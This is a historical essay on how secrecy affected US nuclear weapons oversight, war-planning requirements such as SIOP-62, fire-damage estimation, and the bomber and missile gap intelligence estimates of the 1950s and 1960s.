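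The committee was independent of the President. It ignored his budget ceilings, and from 1957 it used its bills to start projects that the administration opposed. When Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission under Dwight Eisenhower, withheld information, Senator Clinton Anderson fought him so hard that relations settled only after Strauss had left. But Anderson and his colleagues were, as a group, committed to the success of atomic energy, so they had much more reason to expose a commission that was doing too little than to ask whether it was doing too much.

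Personal ties at least appeared to make this worse. Gordon Dean, who chaired the commission from 1950, was McMahon's former law partner and owed him his appointment. Time reported around the end of 1951 that the committee was supposed to substitute for public scrutiny, and that critics now complained that "nobody watches anybody". It found no sign of political interference and thought the commission was running well. Dean admitted he was somewhat uneasy that the public had no part in such important decisions.

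The members sometimes disagreed. In 1949 they spent four months investigating a charge of "incredible mismanagement" against the commission. Time reported that the Democratic majority rejected the charge and that six Republicans voted against the majority's report. But the majority also praised the commission for rescuing a stockpile that had been close to "complete inadequacy" in 1947, which suggests that it was not worried about overbuilding.

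In the early years, the House Appropriations Committee repeatedly challenged the commission's spending, and the Joint Committee usually defended it. The appropriators could not see the restricted information on which the Joint Committee based its case. The commission still had overseers, but secrecy gave one small group of them such an advantage that legislators with doubts could seldom contest what the group told them.

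Secrecy is less likely to have turned the members into advocates, because they promoted civil nuclear power just as keenly and much more of that work was public. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear power industry. Critics of civil reactors could collect evidence about accidents and waste, and by the 1970s they had persuaded enough of Congress to help bring about the committee's abolition in 1977. Critics of the weapons programme had far less evidence to use. Wellerstein (2011), in *The Lost JCAE Hearings*, found that some of the committee's closed hearings had become available only in 2005, 2007 and 2010. The comparison is inexact, since people living near a reactor had their own reasons to object to it, but it suggests that the main effect of secrecy was to protect the committee's enthusiasm from challenge.

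Far more about the arsenal is public now than in McMahon's day, but a recent essay, *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, argues that Congress still accepts the nuclear establishment's claims too readily and fails to use the powers it has.

Symington had the same access but was less committed. He had joined the Joint Committee because the military would not tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas. He was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the commission and the Pentagon, and particularly disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear-powered ships and submarines were costing billions. At a hearing published by the U.S. Congress in the early 1970s, a general from the commission explained to him the size of the stockpile and the reasons for it. In July 1974 Symington introduced a bill meant to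 give the whole Senate the nuclear information it needed for its decisions. The committee replaced it with its own bill, which provided for annual reports to Congress. A White House paper from that year, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, noted that many members of Congress still felt poorly informed, although Congress had created the committee 28 years earlier to oversee the programme on their behalf.

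## How secret war planning raised the number of weapons required

McMahon and Symington wanted to know how many nuclear weapons the United States had. They could not have judged from the number alone whether it was too many, because the requirement came from nuclear war plans that officials guarded very closely. If secrecy let planners inflate the requirement, the inflation should appear in the steps between listing the targets and setting the final number of warheads.

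### From targets to weapons

American planners produced their first requirement for atomic bombs in September 1945, within two weeks of Japan's formal surrender, as Alex Wellerstein describes on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy. The Army Air Forces wanted enough bombs to cripple the Soviet Union's ability to wage war. They listed 66 cities and allowed about three bombs for each, or 204 in all. They added ten bombs for enemy bases and ten for canals and straits, which made 224. From wartime experience they expected only 48 per cent of the bombs to succeed, since some bombers would not get through and some bombs would miss or fail. Dividing 224 by 0.48 gave a requirement of 466 bombs, when the country had enough material for one or two.

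General Groves, who still ran the bomb project, replied that the number was "excessive". He accepted the list of cities but thought the planners wanted more destruction than they needed. He pointed out that Hiroshima no longer functioned as a city, although the bomb had totally destroyed only part of it. Wellerstein calculates that one successful bomb per city would have cut the requirement to about 179.

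Later planners followed much the same steps. They listed targets, decided how much damage each should suffer and how certain they wanted to be of causing it, and estimated how likely a single weapon was to succeed. Suppose a weapon has a 75 per cent chance of reaching its target and, if it arrives, an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. Its overall chance of success, p, is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. Two such weapons both fail 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they succeed 84 per cent of the time. To reach a certainty of P, planners need

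n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

weapons per target, rounded up to a whole number. With p at 0.6, the results are:

| Certainty wanted | Formula gives | Weapons per target | Weapons for 1,000 targets | Targets likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.51 | 2 | 2,000 | 160 |
| 90% | 2.51 | 3 | 3,000 | 64 |
| 97% | 3.83 | 4 | 4,000 | 26 |

Raising the standard from 75 to 97 per cent doubles the number of weapons required for the same targets. As with an attack on missile silos, each extra weapon achieves less: a second weapon per target destroys another 240 targets, but a fourth destroys only about 38 more. The formula assumes that weapons fail independently. If planners have put a target in the wrong place on the map, every weapon aimed at it will probably miss, so the extra weapons add even less than calculated.

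Pessimism about the weapons also raises the number required. A planner who wants 90 per cent certainty of destroying a target needs two weapons if each has an 80 per cent chance of success, three at 60 per cent and five at 40 per cent.

A high standard of certainty can be reasonable. If the targets are airfields full of bombers that could destroy American cities, leaving 16 per cent of the airfields intact might be a disaster. But a reviewer who saw only a requirement for 4,000 warheads could not tell whether the planners had 4,000 targets or 1,000. To question the number, the reviewer would need the target list, the standard of certainty and the estimate of p, all of which were secret.

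### Longer lists and stricter standards

The list of targets grew quickly, as the historian David Rosenberg describes in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). In 1948 planners expected to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The following year the Joint Chiefs of Staff added refineries, power plants and other targets whose destruction would slow a Soviet advance into western Europe. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, they gave priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. That priority led planners to identify some 960 airfields as possible targets by 1955. Each addition had a military reason, and planners kept finding more targets as intelligence improved.

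The Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the Air Force's long-range bombers and, later, its intercontinental missiles. In June 1956 it produced 22 copies of its *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959*. The study lists 3,400 aim points, each of which could cover several neighbouring installations. Nearly a third of these aim points, 1,055, were places that SAC had not precisely located or that it expected to exist based on intelligence projections.

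The study's damage criteria were demanding. SAC wanted a 90 per cent probability of collapsing every above-ground structure at the main targets, although it would accept 75 per cent for a single target if the surrounding group averaged 90. It also wanted craters in the runways. The standard for eastern Europe was lower, at 50 to 70 per cent. Several commands agreed to attack some of the same important airfields in case one command's attack failed. SAC planned to send enough weapons against the most important targets in the first attack to make their destruction nearly certain.

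SAC's reason was that it expected the air war to end before crews could inspect the damage and attack again. An outside reviewer might well have accepted this, but would have found it harder to accept the low-priority targets that received weapons only because other commands had asked for them, or SAC's wish for a 60-megaton bomb in addition to everything else. The study also included a version for a restricted supply of weapons, which had only 1,209 aim points. Censors have removed the number of weapons that each version required.

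Army and Navy planners were able to examine the Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) calculations, and in the summer of 1957 they presented a joint critique showing that SAC was assigning more weapons to its targets than it needed. According to Rosenberg, the excess grew and became more formal over the next three years.

### The first unified war plan

By 1960 several commands had their own plans for nuclear war. In a briefing for President Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) explained that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) intended to strike about half of the scheduled targets and other commands the rest, and that more than one command often had an interest in the same place. To prevent duplication, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates set up a joint planning staff in August 1960 at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, directed it, and most of its members were SAC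 officers. In December the staff completed the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62.

With enough warning, the United States would have sent 3,267 weapons to 1,060 aim points, an average of about three each. The weapons had a combined yield of more than 7,800 megatons. Officials estimated that the attack would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

The Joint Chiefs had told the planners to be at least 75 per cent sure of getting a weapon to each target, but the planners averaged 85 per cent, according to a declassified history cited in Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). If each weapon had a 60 per cent chance of getting through, sending two would give an 84 per cent chance that at least one arrived, so reaching 85 per cent would take a third. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million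 Soviets* (2011), Rosenberg's evidence suggests that the staff wanted up to 97 per cent certainty, but only for the first 200 aim points. At the same odds, reaching 97 per cent would take four weapons per aim point instead of two, which would add 400 weapons, or about an eighth of the plan.

The damage criteria also raised the number of weapons required. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), they called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with a single bomb of about 22 kilotons. Admiral Burke complained that even Hiroshima's ruined factories would not have met the standard. In the *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, he asked the Joint Chiefs to make sure the plan destroyed targets "once instead of several times".

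### How many warheads there were

The official stockpile figures come from two U.S. Department of Energy releases. *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the totals up to 1961, and *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the later ones. Schwartz and his colleagues published somewhat higher numbers. The yearly series in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* closely matches Schwartz's figures for 1953 and 1961, and Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* gives his project's figure for the peak.

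| Year | Official total | Unofficial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 3,057 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 6,444 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 15,468 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 24,156 |
| 1966 | 31,175 | 32,193 (peak) |
| 1967 | 31,255 (peak) | |
| 1989 | 22,217 | |
| 2023 | 3,748 | |

The unofficial figure is about a quarter higher than the official one for 1955 but only 3 per cent higher for 1966. Both series show the same rapid growth. In 1960 the United States built at least 7,178 warheads, or about 20 a day.

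SIOP-62 would have used 3,267 weapons when the stockpile held more than 22,000. Even if every weapon beyond the first on each aim point was unnecessary, the excess would be about 2,200, or a tenth of the stockpile. Schwartz says most of the warheads that existed in 1961 were for the battlefield. Others were for shooting down aircraft or sinking submarines. SAC's calculations therefore cannot directly explain most of the warheads, although they matter more to the cost, because most of the money was spent on delivery vehicles.

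### The effects of fire

The estimate of p depended on what planners counted as damage. SAC's 1956 study and SIOP-62 both relied on blast. A large nuclear explosion also starts fires over a wide area, which can merge into a single mass fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the historian Lynn Eden asks why American planners never systematically included this in their calculations. She considers it very conservative to estimate that fire doubles the damage from a modern nuclear weapon. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) repeats her example of a 300-kiloton explosion above the Pentagon, which would burn everything within 3.5 to 6.4 miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck.

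If counting fire damage had raised a weapon's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, planners who wanted 90 per cent certainty could have sent two weapons to each target instead of three. This would have helped most with cities and factories, but not with runways, because fire does not crater them.

Eden argues that the Air Force learned to think in terms of blast during the Second World War and then got better at predicting what it already measured. Before a 1953 test, officials made a wooden house highly resistant to fire so that they could study the effect of blast on it. She attributes this focus mainly to the organisation's habits, but adds that secrecy hid much of the process from the public.

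Secrecy also let officials hide unwelcome results. In February 1957 John Morse, an assistant to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a Pentagon study had criticised planners for ignoring the "bonus" effects of nuclear weapons and had concluded that lower-yield weapons could be enough. According to Morse, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. The study would have supported smaller weapons rather than fewer, but it challenged the same method of calculating damage.

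The error persisted even though people with clearances had noticed it. In 1952, RAND analysts told officials as senior as President Truman that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm reaching four miles out. In 1960, Burke, Gates and Eisenhower's science adviser all objected that SIOP-62 left out fire. The planning staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and kept its method. This was a real scientific disagreement, since weather and building materials affect how a fire spreads.

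The physicist Harold Brode reopened the question around the end of the 1970s. In a 1983 report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. Brode and his colleagues then developed a method that combined the two. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research because he still thought fire was unpredictable and saw no need to measure it. More openness would have let civilian fire scientists join the argument much earlier, but they might not have persuaded the staff.

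### Seventy per cent of what?

The other long-lasting error was simpler. In April 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told planners that American forces should be able to destroy 70 per cent of the Soviet industry needed for economic recovery after a nuclear war. Schwartz says the staff misread this as a requirement to destroy 70 per cent of every factory.

The difference is large when a few big plants produce most of the output. Suppose a country has 100 factories and the largest 30 account for 70 per cent of its output. Under Schlesinger's instruction, planners needed to target only those 30, but under the staff's reading they had to target all 100. Schwartz estimates that the mistake created a false requirement for perhaps several thousand additional warheads. The mistake lasted until a thorough review of the targeting process years later.

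Misreadings of this kind also happen in open programmes, but very few people could have caught this one, because they needed to see both Schlesinger's guidance and the aim points that the staff had chosen. The officers who created SIOP-62 also created a new category of secret, Extremely Sensitive Information, to restrict who could read the plan. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr 2018) raises the possibility that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself. Civilians usually received a briefing instead, and someone who heard that the plan would destroy 70 per cent of Soviet industry would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

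### Who found the excess

The people who identified these problems nearly all had privileged access. Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha in November 1960, where he and two colleagues heard three days of briefings. The planners stressed that their computer calculations were objective. Kistiakowsky wrote in the *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the process involved so many steps of human judgement that the calculations seemed of very secondary importance. For two major parts of the plan, the staff had run the calculations and then redone the work by judgement.

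Kistiakowsky also saw how the method could create demand for more weapons. Planners would eventually have to plan for the smaller force that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. He warned that if they assigned those weapons inefficiently, they might produce "evidence" that the country did not have enough. He still advised Eisenhower to put SIOP-62 into effect and to change the method for later plans.

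Eisenhower said the briefing had frightened the devil out of him, and he wondered whether SAC should hit each target once instead of ten times. But he had only two months left in office, and he did not change the plan.

The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained too. According to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the Atlantic and Pacific representatives on the planning staff objected that the staff gave Soviet forces a high chance of success and American forces a low one, which would raise the number of weapons per target. The Pacific representative added that planners had simply found a use for every available weapon. Power told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan.

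In 1961 Power used secrecy against a competing analysis. The Navy had tested SIOP-62 in a war game that included civilian organisations which did not normally see such information. Power said this might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the material from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop any games involving SAC's forces. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Joint Chiefs let commanders continue testing the parts of a plan that concerned them, but barred civilian contractors from games based on current plans. Power had legitimate reason to worry, because the game covered the weaknesses of American forces and their methods for getting past Soviet defences. But the new rule excluded some of the few analysts who did not work for the armed services.

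Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill*, the first detailed history of how presidential policy, military strategy and war planning had interacted, did not appear until 1983. According to Burr, it argues that SAC grew more powerful and independent, and that its rivals doubted its strategy but could not restrain it. Rosenberg could write it because the Navy opened Burke's files on the plan in the summer of 1981. He and another researcher, Fred Kaplan, took notes by hand because the archive severely limited copying. The Navy soon classified the files again, and reopened some of them only in 1996.

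The most drastic cuts came around the end of the Cold War. The plan contained 25,000 targets in 1976, 16,000 in 1986 and 2,500 in 1995, according to Brookings. General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, tried to cut what he called "grotesque excesses" from the target lists. He had the access and authority that most earlier critics lacked, but the collapse of the Soviet Union and its alliance had also removed many of the reasons for the targets.

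### Would the arsenal have grown anyway?

Several causes of growth did not depend on secrecy, most obviously rivalry between the armed services. The Army watched SAC's share of the budget grow and proposed nuclear artillery, missiles and land mines of its own. In 1956 and 1957 it put its total requirement at 151,000 warheads. Norris says in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) that General James Gavin gave this figure to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so the Army was not hiding its ambitions from overseers with clearance.

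Admiral Roy Johnson, who was Power's deputy on the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, thought the same motive lay behind SAC's approach to targets. He recalled in 1980 that SAC's officers wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because this raised their prestige and justified more forces and a larger budget. As a Navy officer, Johnson may have been biased against the Air Force, but he had worked on the plan himself.

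Warheads also became easier to make. Hydrogen bombs needed less nuclear explosive for a given yield, and the plants Truman had approved were producing a great deal of it. In 1953 the government committed almost as much money to making nuclear explosive as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. Officials cited the Korean War to justify the expansion, even though they knew the material would come too late for it. The country eventually produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A surplus halted production in 1964, but the warhead stockpile kept growing for another three years. With the plants already running, turning down another warhead would have saved relatively little.

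Eisenhower's strategy may have done the most to raise the number of weapons required. He relied on nuclear weapons because matching the Soviet army in Europe would have cost too much, and his administration said so openly. Rosenberg argues that he deliberately avoided limiting the military's plans. He believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one. He also knew that any limit would help the Democrats in Congress, who were accusing him of letting the country fall behind. Most public pressure in those years was for more weapons. Even SIOP-62 followed guidance that Eisenhower had approved, as Kistiakowsky reminded him.

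Together these causes can explain most of the stockpile's growth without secrecy. They do not explain as well the blast-only damage estimates or the misreading of Schlesinger's guidance, which survived partly because so few people could check the work. Rivalry between the services also produced much of the best criticism of SAC, because the Navy had both the clearance and a reason to look for mistakes. A 2013 Cato Institute paper recommends more competition between the services over nuclear missions. In 1961, however, secrecy kept the rivalry largely inside the Pentagon, and the Navy could not take its case to Congress or to independent scientists.

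Requests for weapons far exceeded purchases, whether or not the public knew about the requests. Budgets limited both the Minuteman and B-1 programmes. Power privately suggested 10,000 Minuteman missiles to Kennedy, and the Air Force eventually bought 2,433. The Air Force publicly planned for 244 B-1 bombers and got 100.

Robert McNamara's record is the best evidence that a stronger check could have worked earlier. During the 1950s the Joint Chiefs had sent their warhead requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission through a military committee. McNamara's office took over stating them. Rosenberg says that the Joint Chiefs' figures from 1961 would have doubled the stockpile by the end of the decade, and that McNamara prevented this. He did so without making the war plans public. He had less success in changing the plans themselves. SIOP-63, the first prepared under him, still required a 90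 per cent expectation of severe damage to Soviet nuclear sites, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

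## How rivals overestimated each other: the bomber and missile gaps

American target lists included Soviet bombers and missiles, so the number of weapons the United States thought it needed depended partly on how many the Soviet Union had. Nobody in Washington knew that number during the 1950s, and the official forecasts were far too high. Many Americans believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, though the United States was ahead both times.

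The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the American intelligence agencies drafted together. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote.

### Counting bombers

In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. According to Fred Kaplan's account, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many Bisons as it had flown. They worked out the factory's floor space from wartime German photographs, assumed that two shifts of workers would get faster with practice, and added a second factory that they expected to open later. The 1956 estimate forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years.

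The CIA's economic division, which was studying Soviet military spending, found that the Air Force had wrongly assumed the factory built Bison bombers in batches of ten. The tail numbers in photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building the bombers in batches of five, so it was producing about half as many as the Air Force thought.

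The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. It also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. Kaplan argues that this belief made analysts accept evidence that fitted it and discount the rest. A strong enemy also helped the Air Force's budget, which was Ellsberg's complaint about the missile estimates.

American forecasts of the Soviet bomber force soon fell. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compares the 1957 estimate, which gave the Soviet Union 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, with the 1958 estimate, which gave it 100 to 200. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara put the actual force at about 150 in September 1961. The United States then had 555 B-52s and more than a thousand older medium bombers. Schwartz adds that alarm about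 a bomber gap widened the American lead.

### Counting missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts stopped worrying about bombers and forecast 500 Soviet missiles instead. According to Kaplan, they had no solid evidence for this figure, and the Air Force had more or less replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

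The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls the December 1957 estimate the most exaggerated. The table shows how forecasts for mid-1961 changed. From 1960, the agencies counted launchers because missiles cannot be fired without them.

| Estimate made | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Low end of the main range |
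| August 1960 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for that month) | | |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The agencies disagreed even more about later years. In an August 1960 estimate that contained 36 dissenting footnotes, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The actual number of launchers was 91.

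All these agencies faced the same Soviet secrecy and had access to much the same evidence. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles, and the Army and Navy stood to get more money if the Air Force got fewer. British analysts, who had no stake in American military budgets, used similar raw intelligence and estimated Soviet intercontinental missiles more accurately than the Americans did. Soviet secrecy therefore explains the wide range of estimates better than it explains why the Air Force chose the highest.

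### Boasts, spy planes and satellites

Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no well-placed agent in its missile programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. CIA analysts studied the claim and accepted it as fact.

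There was evidence against the missile gap. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles, whereas Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, had found that a new missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use. CIA analysts later calculated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. But much of the Soviet Union was still hidden from them, and they decided that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not prove there were none. Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command went further and argued that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

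The U-2 spy planes photographed the main missile test centres but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, in the north. According to Weapons and Warfare, Plesetsk had the only four missiles of the first type that the Soviet Union ever deployed.

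In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground, which mattered because analysts had to establish that large numbers of missiles were absent. By the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that many suspected missile bases were not missile bases or had barely been started. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the government had apparently decided in 1958 to build only a few while it developed better ones.

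Satellite photographs corrected the worst overestimate, and satellites later helped to monitor arms control treaties. But better intelligence did not always reduce the demand for weapons, because the same photographs, as Norris notes, added to the American target list.

### How a worst-case estimate can drive an arms race

Suppose a state has 10 missiles and hides them. Its rival knows only that the state has tested a missile and has a factory, and estimates that it has between 10 and 200. The rival could lose a war if it prepares for too few, whereas preparing for too many would waste money. It therefore builds 200 missiles, openly, because its legislature has to approve the spending. The first state sees them and starts building to match. When it reaches 200 some years later, the rival's analysts conclude that their high estimate was right, even though the first state built most of its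 missiles in response to the rival's.

Each government in this example behaves sensibly given what it knows. McNamara (1967) defended this kind of planning in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco, saying, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case."

Suppose a satellite then narrows the estimate to between 10 and 25 before the rival has finished building. If uncertainty was why the rival planned 200 missiles, it should cut its plans sharply. If it still builds 200, it probably had other reasons. The test is imperfect, because missiles take years to build and a government must also guess what the other side will do next.

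The Soviet Union faced less uncertainty than the United States. In its February estimate, the CIA (1960) assumed that Soviet planners could learn enough from open sources to judge American missile programmes. This fits the example, in which one state hides its force and the other builds in public.

### What American officials kept from Americans

The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had, and the US government hid much of its evidence about Soviet missiles from voters and most of Congress.

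In the summer of 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, heard from a Convair executive that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Convair stood to sell more missiles if the threat was large. An interagency committee found nothing to support the claim and suspected that the executive's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington still gave Eisenhower a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests.

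Symington did not know about the U-2 flights, although the Soviet government did. Eisenhower still had reasons to keep quiet about them. Announcing the flights would have meant publicly admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace, and releasing details of the photographs would have revealed which areas the planes had missed.

Senators heard some of the secret estimates. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, gave the new forecast to two Senate committees in a closed hearing and said the Air Force expected faster growth after 1962. The forecast was now based on what Soviet planners probably intended to build rather than the most they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed, and the senators remained sceptical.

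Full disclosure in 1960 would have shown how weak the evidence was, but it would not have ended the scare, because the main official forecast was still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft note for briefing Congress that the evidence on missile production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave numbers anyway because the missiles were so important.

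Secrecy also misled people who had clearances. Ellsberg's employer, RAND, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958, just before the forecasts began to fall, and its analysts then got their figures from the Air Force. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with as few as 150 missiles. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected only about 50 in mid-1961.

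### A public scare

The missile gap was nonetheless one of the loudest public arguments of the Cold War, and most of the pressure was for more weapons. It influenced the very close presidential election of 1960, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). Sputnik and the failures of American test launches were public news. A Secretary of Defense had told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, accused Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defences.

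The CIA's internal history concludes that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. This counts against the idea that open debate restrains weapons programmes, but the public was arguing about figures it could not check. In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the Air Force's high estimate had leaked to Congress and become public. Secrecy then prevented Eisenhower from explaining why he doubted it. We can therefore learn little from the episode about how voters would have reacted to the evidence itself.

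McNamara also recalled discovering, within about a month of taking office in January 1961, that the gap favoured the United States. He said so to a group of reporters in what he thought was a private conversation, and it made headlines that afternoon. In a note from the same weeks, Kent was much less certain about Soviet missiles. McNamara may have been thinking mainly of all strategic weapons, not just missiles, since he remembered about 6,000 American warheads against some 300 Soviet ones.

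### Why 1,000 Minuteman missiles?

On 21 September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. A few days later, the White House received McNamara's draft plan for American nuclear forces. If worst-case estimates had been driving the programme, the plan should have called for much smaller forces than earlier plans did.

Its main weapon was the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that the Air Force kept in widely spaced underground silos. McNamara recommended 900 of them by mid-1967 and 1,100 two years later, plus 100 on mobile launchers. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos by 1967 and 300 mobile ones. McNamara knew the Soviet force was small. He put it at 25 to 50 launchers, slightly above the new estimate.

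McNamara no longer worried that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles, but uncertainty about those it might build still affected his plans. He wanted enough weapons to strike Soviet forces after a Soviet attack while keeping others in reserve to threaten cities. His list for 1967 contained between 1,350 and 2,200 targets. He gave a single figure for cities, airfields and most other categories, so the whole range came from missile sites. The list included 400 to 1,100 hardened sites for intercontinental missiles, although he said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening any.

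Better intelligence also helped him resist the Air Force. He was confident that the United States would discover a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, and he proposed expanding factory capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month. The country could then wait for evidence before buying the extra missiles. He calculated that the forces the services wanted would cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own and destroy few additional targets. Even under pessimistic assumptions, either his force or theirs would destroy 68 per cent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities in 1967.

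*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of Kennedy's other advisers thought McNamara's plan was still too large to justify on "purely military grounds", especially given the latest intelligence. They were unsure whether a bigger American force would prompt the Soviet Union to build more. They also expected trouble at home, because many Americans seemed to think that security required ever more missiles, and the administration would be telling them for the first time that the country was approaching the number it needed.

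By then the government had ordered 600 Minutemen. It had prepared the previous budget in the winter and spring of 1961, when the official estimates still forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles. Soviet secrecy may therefore have influenced the first 600 more than the 400 that followed.

The later documents give a stronger reason to doubt that uncertainty about Soviet forces determined the final number of missiles. The State Department's *October 1963* includes a note on McNamara's latest plan from Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser. Kaysen noticed that McNamara had changed his main argument every year while the number of missiles stayed roughly the same. The comparison below comes from the attachment, which the department also published. The missile totals include submarine and older land-based missiles.

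| Plan made in | Main argument | US missiles planned | Urgent Soviet targets expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Striking Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the US | 2,163 | 848 |
| 1963, for 1969 | Being able to destroy Soviet society | 1,972 | 750 |

The number of urgent targets fell by more than a third, but the planned force hardly changed. Kaysen suggested that McNamara might have chosen the smallest numbers "the Services will accept". He thought 950 Minutemen would do almost as well as the 1,200 in the 1963 plan and save about a billion dollars over five years. But he did not press the point, partly because little of the saving would come in the next budget and partly because a cut would give Barry Goldwater's supporters something to attack.

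Kaysen also criticised McNamara's worst-case reasoning. McNamara had tested his force against six unfavourable assumptions at once, including a larger Soviet force and less reliable American missiles. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, which Kaysen considered generous, the chance of all six together was (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. If one intelligence failure made several of them true together, the chance would be higher, but 250 extra missiles would still be hard to justify on that basis.

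The planned number of Minuteman missiles changed over time. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert (1962) told Kennedy that it was 800, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine it at one time reached 2,000. The United States deployed 1,000. In his 1967 speech, McNamara kept to roughly the figure he had given in 1964, 400 weapons of about a megaton each, although the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert.

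Soviet secrecy and the inflated estimates it allowed probably helped to start the Minuteman build-up. The Air Force's demands and the administration's fear of looking weak better explain why it continued to 1,000 missiles after satellites had found so few on the Soviet side, and neither depended on a mistaken count of Soviet missiles.

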